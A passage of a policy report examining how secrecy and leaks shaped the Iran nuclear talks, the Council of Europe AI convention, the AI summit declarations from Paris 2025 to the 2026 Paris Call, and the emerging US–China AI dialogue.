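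The Sultan of Oman acted as go-between, and the early meetings took place in Oman from 2012. The talks sped up after June 2013, when Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on easing the dispute. The United States told Israel and its own negotiating partners about the channel only that autumn. On 24 November 2013 Iran and the six powers announced an interim accord in Geneva. Iran would freeze or roll back the most worrying parts of its programme for six months in exchange for limited sanctions relief, while the parties negotiated a permanent agreement.

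The Associated Press revealed the secret meetings within hours of the accord. It had received a tip about one of them in the spring, but American officials disputed the details and it could not confirm the story. The timing probably mattered a great deal, because by November the talks had produced a result that leaders on both sides could defend. In March, Iran still had a president hostile to compromise, and the talks had achieved nothing that would justify the risk. Disclosure halfway through can end a deal, as in Putnam's example of the American and Iranian governments' trade of arms for hostages, which collapsed when it was exposed. Martin Indyk, then at the Brookings Institution, defended the secrecy by saying "Negotiations are like mushrooms: They grow in the dark", which he thought was especially true of talks between old enemies.

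### Partners who found out late

American diplomats still had to bring the text to the official talks, with partners who had not helped write it. At a meeting in Geneva in early November, the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, said publicly that the draft was too lenient, particularly on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. The ministers left without a deal and reached one two weeks later. France's objections were substantive, so it might have held out even if the Americans had consulted it from the start, but it could then have raised them privately and months earlier. The Danish hosts in Copenhagen had run into the same problem.

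Israel, which was not a party to the talks, was harder to satisfy. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the interim accord a "historic mistake" and in March 2015 urged the US Congress to reject the permanent agreement then taking shape. The month before, the White House had accused Israeli officials of releasing selective and misleading details of the American position, and American officials acknowledged that they were withholding some information from Israel as a result. An ally that expects to lose from an agreement can leak what it knows, which leads its partner to tell it less and gives it even less reason to keep quiet. Israel would almost certainly have opposed the agreement even if it had learned of the Oman channel earlier, so the late disclosure worsened an existing dispute.

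### Leaked drafts and an undisclosed inspection plan

Drafts also leaked from the later talks. In March 2015 the Associated Press reported that one draft would limit Iran to about 6,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The final limit was close to this, and the leak did not stop the deal.

A disagreement over summaries caused as much trouble. In April the parties agreed on a framework in Lausanne but issued only a short joint statement. The United States published a much longer fact sheet, which Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed as spin. As in May 1971, each side was publicly describing an unfinished agreement.

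The parties published the complete agreement on 14 July 2015. On the same day Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, agreed on a plan to settle old questions about whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. The part covering the military site at Parchin was confidential. Two Republican members of Congress learned of it from agency officials in Vienna and denounced it as a secret side deal. In August the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of the Parchin arrangement, under which Iranians would collect samples at the site themselves.

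The agency's director, Yukiya Amano, rejected the suggestion that it had handed inspections over to Iran, and said he was legally bound to keep such arrangements confidential. Like the trade officials, he could not answer his critics without breaking his own organization's rules. Iranians did take samples at Parchin that September, and the agency said it had monitored the process. But the public had first heard of the procedure from opponents and a leaked draft.

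Some of the details deserved protection, because inspections can expose military secrets unrelated to the agreement. But the agency could perhaps have announced the general method, such as who takes the samples and who watches, without describing the site. An AI agreement that allowed inspections of data centres would raise the same choice, and the Iranian case suggests that it is better to announce the method before someone else does.

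### Early gains and later costs

Wanis-St. John's account of back channels fits both cases. Secrecy keeps out people who might wreck a fragile negotiation. It also makes negotiators less accountable, which gives them more flexibility but lets them agree to things their own side might not want. The benefits therefore tend to come early, when two enemies need to find out whether a deal is possible, and the problems come later, when the people who were excluded have to draft the details, approve the agreement or live under it.

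In the SALT case, most of the later harm was confusion and delay, because the senators who had to approve the treaty supported it overwhelmingly. The Iran agreement had no such support. President Obama did not submit it as a treaty, and 58 of the 100 senators sided with its opponents in September 2015, two short of the 60 needed to force a vote on rejecting it. His successor, Donald Trump, withdrew from it in May 2018.

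That hostility had more to do with Iran itself and with party politics than with the Oman channel. But a back channel does nothing to build support at home, and a leader who has one can be tempted to put off that work. A secret channel on AI might let two governments find out whether each would accept limits on its most powerful models, but they would still have to persuade legislators, companies and allies afterwards, some of whom would resent having heard so late.

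## The Council of Europe's AI convention: drafting behind closed doors

Drafting of the first binding international treaty on AI began in an open committee, but governments moved it behind closed doors partway through. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the treaty in May 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it deals more with discrimination, surveillance and election interference than with catastrophic risks from frontier models. It excludes national defence, which is outside the organisation's mandate. But the negotiators argued most over whether to bind private companies, and any agreement on frontier AI would have to settle the same question.

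### From an open committee to a closed group

From 2019 to 2021 an expert committee called CAHAI worked out what a treaty might contain. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), a post by three critics of the later closure, says that civil society observers attended all of the committee's meetings and contributed suggestions. The committee adopted its recommendations unanimously, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of those observers.

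The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a successor body, began work on the treaty in April 2022. It included the Council's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Its chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, circulated the first draft, known as the "zero draft", only to delegations.

The committee met again from 21 to 23 September 2022. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session records that some delegations wanted a smaller drafting group and wanted to publish a description of the text only after agreeing on its main elements. The committee set up a drafting group of "potential Parties", meaning governments and the EU, which excluded the NGOs and companies that had been attending as observers.

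Several observers protested when the committee next met, in January 2023. They asked to join the drafting group or, failing that, to sit in silently. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session records that four member states supported letting them observe more closely. Schneider replied that the committee had already decided, and that involving outsiders in a treaty did not mean opening every discussion to them. As a compromise, he proposed that the full committee meet before and after each drafting session, and that observers be able to suggest wording at both meetings. Observers would also receive the new text and the reasons for the changes within days of each session. The committee kept the closed group on these terms, which gave transparency in rationale to the observers but not to the general public.

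### The American request and the disputed decision

That month the news outlet Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for the closed group "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". The civil liberties group Statewatch quotes the report at length in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the committee had never formally decided the matter in September. They said the Council of Europe's secretariat wrote the American proposal into the minutes as if delegates had adopted it, because it was under American pressure and wanted the United States to sign the treaty.

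The official record partly contradicts this. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) is dated 23 September, the last day of the meeting, and already includes the drafting group. Its final item is the committee's adoption of the list. The secretariat therefore probably did not invent the decision months later. But the secretariat handled the paperwork, and the list does not show whether anyone voted. Delegates who let a list of decisions pass at the end of a three-day meeting could honestly believe they had never agreed to one item on it. In January the members heard the objections and upheld the closure, so they had made a decision by then, even if they had not made one before.

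The United States could not have imposed this alone, because it took part only as an observer state. Schneider put the question to the voting members, most of them European, and they went along with the American preference.

About a week after the Euractiv report, Statewatch published the zero draft, a draft method for assessing risks, and comments that governments, companies and NGOs had submitted by early September. The committee's agenda lists the zero draft as restricted, so someone with access had presumably leaked it. Several other delegations asked for the treaty to cover companies, but the British comments, which officials wrote while the country was between governments, did not. The Swiss authorities had asked for the draft to be made public. This was compatible with the position of Schneider, himself Swiss, who was defending closed meetings at the time, because a committee can publish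 drafts and still keep its discussions private.

Statewatch's article also wrongly said that the zero draft applied only to AI in the public sector. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The error made the starting point look weaker than it was, but readers could check the claim because Statewatch had also posted the draft.

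According to Chambers and Partners' *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Council itself published a revised draft in February 2023. It released further drafts in July and December. From then on, outsiders could follow the text but could not tell which government wanted which wording.

### How the clause on private companies changed

The zero draft would have required states to apply the treaty to public and private actors. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, kept almost the same phrase in its scope clause but weakened the provisions that followed. In areas such as health, housing and finance, states would have had to ensure that AI systems complied with existing law, insofar as that law required companies to respect human rights. The revised draft also dropped the zero draft's article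 banning certain practices, such as social scoring that limits people's access to essential services.

Schneider and the secretariat prepared this revision before the January meeting, where the committee was still arguing about who could attend the drafting sessions. So the text was already weaker when the closed group began work. Some of the pressure had also come in open session in September 2022, when some delegations argued, with NGO representatives in the room, for focusing mainly on public authorities. The minutes do not name those delegations.

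In June 2023 Euractiv reported that it had seen an American proposal to apply the treaty only to public bodies unless a government chose to extend it to companies. Squire Patton Boggs (2024), a law firm, calls this an "opt-in model" and contrasts it with the European Commission's aim of covering both sectors by default. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in July, mentioned neither public nor private actors in its scope clause. Schneider had drafted that clause with the secretariat's help, and the committee had not yet discussed it. Because the clause exempted nobody, it arguably covered companies, but a government that wanted to leave them out could have disputed that.

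The disagreement was plain in the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, which had three competing versions of the clause:

- Option A covered all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, again without mentioning companies.
- Option B applied the treaty in full to public authorities and those acting for them, and asked states to take "appropriate steps" on private companies.
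- Option C covered everyone in principle, but let states address the risks from private companies "progressively".

The committee reached a stalemate over the clause in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty covered companies.

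The committee finished the text on 14 March. According to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe's AI treaty*, the European Commission and the American delegation did most of the bargaining over scope between themselves, and the full committee met late one evening to deal with the contentious points. By the end, most governments in the closed drafting group were therefore not taking part in the main negotiations.

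In the final text, which the Council of the EU (2024) reproduces, each state must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must also declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies or take other measures to do this. CADE notes that the state can change its declaration at any time.

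The few declarations so far show how much discretion the clause leaves. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". If an agreement on frontier AI copied the clause, its most important obligations would depend on such declarations, because private companies build most of the leading models.

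### Who campaigned, and with what information

Campaigners relied mainly on the drafts that the Council of Europe published. In July 2023 AlgorithmWatch and ten other organisations signed a joint statement against watering down the treaty. Müller's *Battle in Strasbourg* presented the statement as a response to narrow state interests and company lobbying. In early 2024 about 50 organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and the European Broadcasting Union, asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally. Their letter, ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, cites the "publicly available Draft Convention" as evidence that some states wanted to leave companies out.

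Industry campaigned too. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes how three technology associations urged the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, not to support binding requirements for companies, in response to a CAIDP letter that asked for the opposite. Publishing drafts had therefore helped both sides, and the industry groups were lobbying a government that already agreed with them.

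According to CADE's *Council of Europe* (2024), the journalist Luca Bertuzzi published the finished text before its official release. The committee had already sent it to the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body, which restricted access until it had examined the text. The bargaining was over by then, though the organisation's parliamentary assembly, PACE, could still give an opinion. PACE repeated its view that the convention should cover private actors, but the governments kept their compromise.

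The disclosures of early 2023 probably influenced the campaign most, because they showed who had asked for secrecy and roughly why. They look like offensive leaks, since the anonymous sources were complaining about pressure from a government that wanted weaker terms, whereas most leaks in trade talks were defensive. This is only one case and the leakers' motives are a guess, but it suggests that people who want stronger rules may do more of the leaking when a treaty would restrain companies.

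### Did closing the doors bring in the non-Europeans?

Defenders of closed drafting can point to the number of signatures. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and had 21 signatories by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. All five governments that had threatened to stay out have signed, as has Uruguay. The United States also made a concession. Its opt-in proposal would have let governments ignore private companies altogether, but the final text requires them to take some action on companies and declare what it is. This fits the argument that negotiators can make concessions more easily when nobody outside is watching.

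The Verfassungsblog post suggests that the organisation was following the precedent of its 2001 convention on cybercrime, which the United States, Canada and Japan later joined. It contrasts this with the more recent update of the privacy convention, in which civil society took part. The United States is not a party to the privacy convention, but it also has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so its absence is weak evidence about the effects of open drafting.

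However, closing the sessions did not achieve its stated purpose. Newspapers reported the American position on companies from 2023, more than a year before the deal, and the United States still compromised and signed. At most, the closed sessions hid how and when each side gave way. It is also hard to argue that they sped up the talks, since the committee missed its original deadline of September 2023 by about six months, partly because the EU was not ready. Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) explains that EU countries could not negotiate until the Commission had a mandate, which pushed the November 2022 meeting back to January.

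Critics argue that closing the drafting sessions removed the people most likely to resist weaker terms. In ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), NGOs noted that the drafting group had also excluded participants from within the Council of Europe. The argument is weaker on the coverage of private companies, because the NGOs had no vote and the EU was in the room arguing for the coverage they wanted. The five governments' strongest leverage was their threat not to sign, which they could have made just as effectively in an open meeting.

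The critics' case is stronger on national security. The zero draft excluded only national defence and let states restrict some individual rights on security grounds. Under the final text, states need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption, as ARTICLE 19 pointed out when it introduced the NGOs' open letter, so the two main negotiating parties had less reason to oppose each other here than on companies. Independent observers would probably have contributed most on national security, because nobody else at the negotiations had much interest in objecting.

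The drafting group's records, with dates and countries' names, could help decide between the two accounts by showing whether the United States softened its position in private exchanges or only after the public row of early 2024. The American delegation's instructions might also show whether the United States would have left if NGOs had been allowed to observe silently, which was the least they had asked for. If it would have stayed, a weaker rule could have secured everything the closure did.

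The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. The EU's parliament had approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American ratification looks unlikely because the United States has since turned against global AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. If the eventual parties are nearly all European, governments that mostly wanted the convention to cover companies will have accepted a weaker clause to win over countries that never joined.

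## The AI summits: the leaked Paris statement and what followed

The AI summits bring together political leaders, AI companies and researchers roughly once a year. Diplomats write each summit's declaration in a matter of weeks, whereas governments spent about two years negotiating the Council of Europe's convention. None of the summit declarations is legally binding.

### How a host writes a declaration

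The host government drafts the text and sends it to other governments, which reply privately with objections and alternative wording. According to Worldcrunch, diplomats and experts usually settle most of the text over several weeks and leave a few disputed passages in brackets for the leaders to resolve. The date of the summit is fixed, so a government that still dislikes the wording on the last day can only sign or decline to sign.

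The first two summits produced safety agreements by this route. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 signatories agreed that AI poses significant risks, including from systems that escape human control, and promised policies based on those risks. In Seoul in May 2024, as Transformer's *Leaked* recounts, governments agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risk would be severe if not reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Companies made separate safety commitments in Seoul.

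### The draft and the adopted text

France and India chaired that next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The week before, the newsletter Transformer published in full a draft statement dated 30 January, which several sources had given it. The draft did not mention the thresholds.

On 7 February EU delegations received a restricted copy, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Prime Minister of Canada later published the adopted text. The three versions compare as follows on safety and governance:

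| Passage | Draft of 30 January | EU copy of 7 February | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries taking part | Blank | Blank | "Over 100" |
| Priorities for AI | "Safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities | Same | Same |
| Safety in the governance paragraph | One of many topics for a "global reflection" | Same | Same |
| Existing work on governance | Signatories "take notes" of it | Signatories have worked towards "a mapping" of it | Same as the January draft |
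| Bletchley and Seoul | Signatories praise both summits and note the voluntary commitments | Same | Same |
| Further work on safety | Risks to "information integrity", and AI transparency | Same | Same |
| Limit to civil uses of AI | None | In a footnote | None |

The paragraph on safety is identical in all three, including the typo "though the creation", where the drafters plainly meant "through".

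The sentence on existing governance work is harder to explain, because the adopted wording matches the older draft, not the later copy. Negotiators may have changed the sentence and then changed it back, or the Council's staff may have circulated wording that the French had already replaced. If the first explanation is right, governments were still bargaining over governance in the last week. The footnote may have dropped out when somebody copied the text.

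### What critics said about the draft

Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft consisted of platitudes and had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it a "wasted opportunity". Another expert, who spoke anonymously, thought governments should at least have declared that they would prepare for artificial general intelligence, which companies might be able to build within a few years.

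Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, was more positive. He welcomed a planned observatory on AI's energy use, which matched recommendations his organisation had collected in a consultation before the summit. Outsiders may therefore have had some influence on the topics even though the wording was confidential.

The weak safety passage was probably deliberate. The summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", and according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, President Macron wanted the event to be about optimism and opportunity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that organisations presenting on company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city. Campaigners who wanted stronger wording were opposing the host's whole plan for the summit, and they had only a few days left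 when they saw a draft.

### Why the US and the UK did not sign

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom are not on the list, although both had signed the declarations at the earlier summits.

The American government came closest to publicly explaining its refusal to sign in a speech by Vice President JD Vance on the final day. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) quotes his warnings that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that AI must stay free of "ideological bias". Vance did not go through the statement's wording. According to *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, an official from a signatory country who was present at the talks said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. heise online's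 *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that they objected to the calls for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. The two accounts are compatible, and the Americans had reportedly pushed to remove such phrases.

The British government said it agreed with much of the text but felt the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later.

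Part of the British government's explanation for not signing is unconvincing. The footnote in the EU copy limited the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", the first of which Britain had hosted. A text about civil uses could hardly address national security in depth, and that limit had not stopped the government from signing before. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

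Many observers suspected that Britain was following the Americans. Downing Street denied it, and in the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position. This is hard to believe, since newspapers had been reporting the American objections. A British government source cited by PYMNTS gave a more specific reason, that Britain could not get some of the declaration's language amended. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests, more generously, that Britain may have been defending what it had begun at Bletchley.

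### What the leak changed

The leak did not change the substance of the text. Afterwards, the French only filled in the number of countries, spelled out one abbreviation and corrected a capital letter. Diplomats had finished nearly all the wording before Transformer published it, and reopening the text would have meant consulting dozens of governments again within days. If the leakers hoped to strengthen the statement, which would make this an offensive leak, they were too late. They may have had another aim, such as warning that the Americans would refuse to sign. Transformer did not report why its sources came forward.

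The leak probably did not change which countries signed either. The American and British governments were in the talks and already had the draft, so they learned nothing new when a newsletter published it. Transformer predicted the American refusal from the wording alone. Bradley said that if the Americans declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. Britain did decline, but there is no evidence that ministers were acting on Bradley's advice.

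Prime Minister Keir Starmer's absence from the summit is one possible exception. The official reason was domestic business, but International Intrigue passed on a rumour that he had cancelled after the leak exposed the disagreement between the Americans and the Europeans. The rumour is unconfirmed, but the leak could plausibly have had this effect, because a government can more easily stay on good terms with two partners while their disagreement is private.

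The leak did change what people expected. On 10 February, the day before countries signed, UKTN (2025) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had presumably read the leaked draft, criticised the declaration for containing no tools for holding companies accountable. By then the French were playing down the declaration's importance, as heise online and International Intrigue both noticed. The French may have done so because the Americans had told them privately that they would not sign. A source close to the organisers said the American refusal was no surprise. The public would have read the same text on 11 February anyway, so the leak brought the criticism forward by about a week.

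### New Delhi: 91 signatories

India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States and the United Kingdom signed. Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026), which reproduces the declaration in Chinese translation, lists 91 signatories by 24 February: 89 countries (including China and Russia), the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. More than 80 countries signed at first, and the rest joined over the following days.

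The declaration's wording helps explain why so many could sign. Its seven themed sections, on subjects from energy to scientific research, each describe some measure as voluntary, and the preamble promises respect for national sovereignty. On safety, signatories recognise the importance of secure systems, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that encourage innovation while protecting the public interest. They also note the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing tools and benchmarks. Like the Paris statement, the declaration sets no risk thresholds.

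It is unclear whether a draft of the New Delhi declaration leaked, and much less is known about how the governments reached its wording than in the case of Paris. The Paris leak let outsiders compare two stages of the text and see that almost nothing had changed. Without an earlier version of the New Delhi declaration, they can't tell whether the Indian hosts removed stronger language to win over the Americans or never proposed it. Showing how a text changed is a modest benefit of leaks, largely separate from any influence on the talks, and a host could provide it by publishing its first draft afterwards.

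### Paris again: one declaration under two names

On 9 November 2026 Macron held a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and many joined by video. That evening the French presidency published the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The next day the Dutch foreign ministry published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which looks like a second agreement. The Prime Minister of Canada combined the two names in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

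These are copies of one document, though they differ in two ways. They open with the same sentences and set out the same three groups of commitments, and the Canadian and Dutch copies both give 9 November as the signing date.

In the French and Dutch copies, the parties agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian copy lacks "verification". Governments probably posted slightly different late versions, which would mean that the parties were still adjusting the text on the day. Verification is the most demanding item on that list, so its late addition or removal would deserve an explanation, but none of the three copies contains one.

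The lists of signatories also differ:

| | Canadian copy | Dutch copy |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six |
| Additional countries | None | Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Ten | Nine, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society groups | Four | None listed |

Canada noted that the statement was open to new endorsements, so the three extra countries may have joined overnight. That would not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) still counted six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November, several hours after the Dutch list appeared. The British signature is therefore likely but not certain. Libnanews reported in *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) that London wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in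 2027, which at least suggests that the British were interested in the outcome.

Officials and companies must have settled most of the wording before the meeting, since 50 people on a video call can't have drafted two pages of commitments in an afternoon, even though the parties refer in the text to "today's discussions". Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported the meeting three days ahead, but no leaked draft seems to have reached the press.

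The Paris Call goes much further on safety than the statement of February 2025. Its signatories name loss of control over AI as a risk. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for company employees who want to report serious risks. If these channels worked, they might give some employees an alternative to leaking to a journalist, but they would not help diplomats who object to a draft treaty.

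The main parties that did not sign were the United States, China, Google and Meta, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The stronger text therefore had narrower support. Nearly everyone signed in New Delhi, where governments promised very little about safety, but the two countries with the most advanced AI industries did not sign the Paris statement, which promised more. Two declarations are too few to prove a rule, and the list of Paris signatories also depended on whom Macron invited.

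Even the stronger text is not binding. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no shared limits on how much risk is acceptable. The parties agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incident reports "would help". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reports. On 10 November AI100, a Stanford University project that assesses AI every few years, made the same criticism of summit declarations in general. The AI100 report described them as having no legal force and found that attention had shifted from safety to economic benefits, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026).

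### Does a short deadline leave less to leak?

In one sense it clearly does. The simple formula from the climate talks, again with a one in a thousand chance that any one person leaks in a month, gives a much lower risk for short talks. The headcounts below are guesses, with two officials for each government in the first and last rows:

| Talks | People with the draft | Months | Chance of at least one leak |
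|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, 2025 | 200 | 1 | 18% |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 100 | ½ | 5% |
| Council of Europe convention | 116 | 24 | 94% |

The Paris statement still leaked, and from several sources. If those 200 people leaked independently, the chance of two or more doing so in a month would be about 2 per cent. So either far more people had the draft or the leakers shared a reason to leak it, and both are likely. The summit drew participants from over 100 countries, and the EU copy went to the delegations of all its member states. If 1,000 people had seen the draft, the chance of at least one leak in a month would have been 63 per cent. A short negotiation is easy to keep confidential only if the text also stays within a small group.

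A company or ministry that can ignore a non-binding declaration has little reason to risk a defensive leak. This may be why nobody seems to have leaked the Paris Call, although companies were among the parties and the text concerned their internal operations. An offensive leaker, however, might want to expose a text because it commits nobody to anything. Critics who responded to the 2025 draft complained about what it left out.

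Non-binding status also does not protect a text that people care about for other reasons. The Danish draft that leaked at Copenhagen was a non-binding political agreement too, but it included emission targets and sums of money, and most governments had no part in writing it. The Paris statement had no such numbers, and the governments that disliked it had seen it in advance.

Leaks aside, the short deadline meant that specialists in model testing saw the French draft only in February. Had they seen it in December, when it was still easy to change, they could have told the French what was missing. A host that wanted their advice could publish its own draft a month or two before the summit, as the European Commission did with its opening proposals on trade. The French might still have ignored the advice, given how they had planned the summit.

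If governments turn the Paris Call's promises on shutdown mechanisms and outside testing into binding rules, companies will have something to lose and the talks will take longer. The summits' experience would then be a poor guide to how often such talks leak, and the Council of Europe's experience would be a better one.

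## The US–China talks on AI

Each AI summit ended with a joint declaration. The United States and China, which have the two most advanced AI industries, have instead described their own AI talks in separate readouts, so outsiders have to compare the two accounts to work out what the governments agreed. The only source for the most striking claim so far, about AI in war, is one American official.

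### From Geneva to Shenzhen

According to Fudan University, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held a single round, behind closed doors, in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards the White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the lack of progress partly to who was in the delegations, and recommends pairing senior officials with technical experts.

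*China-US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, describes a two-year freeze after the Geneva round but credits it with a later agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their readouts.

The talks restarted under President Trump, who visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

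Some of the preparations became public unofficially. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) recounts a July Reuters report, which cited several unnamed sources, of a plan to meet in September. In early September, Nikkei reported that the Americans planned to raise cyberattacks by AI and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Readers can't tell whether these reports came from leaks or from plants, which are official disclosures disguised as leaks.

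On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, in offices lent by JPMorgan. Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer ruled out any discussion of export controls on chips, a subject Beijing has long wanted to reopen. Bessent told reporters about the proposal, but the Chinese summary listed AI among the subjects discussed without mentioning the proposal.

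China accepted Bessent's proposal within a week. Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 and 25 September, and late on the second evening the White House announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. A few hours earlier, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. They work on crisis communication at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and knew about the proposal, so the two governments seem to have kept China's acceptance confidential until the announcement.

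The presidents met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

### Did the November exchange take place?

In September the two governments promised another exchange on AI by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as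 due. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session since.

The two governments may have held a session on AI that they have not yet announced, because officials sometimes announce meetings late. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that China's commerce ministry disclosed on 19 November that a new US–China Board of Trade had first met by video six days earlier. The governments could also count the Shenzhen summit as a session, since they had promised only an "exchange". But the presidents had an hour and also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, so they can hardly have compared methods of testing models.

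If the talks did slip, the loose wording spared both governments from admitting it. It also means nobody outside can show that either of them broke the promise.

### The September texts compared

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both governments' statements. They match almost sentence for sentence, so officials probably agreed on a common wording and each side then adapted it:

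| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Agenda | Views on the risks and benefits of SI | Views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
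| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" and that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese government wrote "AI" the next day and again in November. Xi may have accepted the term only for American use, or the White House may have overstated what he said. The name itself matters little, but in this case anyone can check the White House's claim about a joint decision against Chinese documents, and the two don't match.

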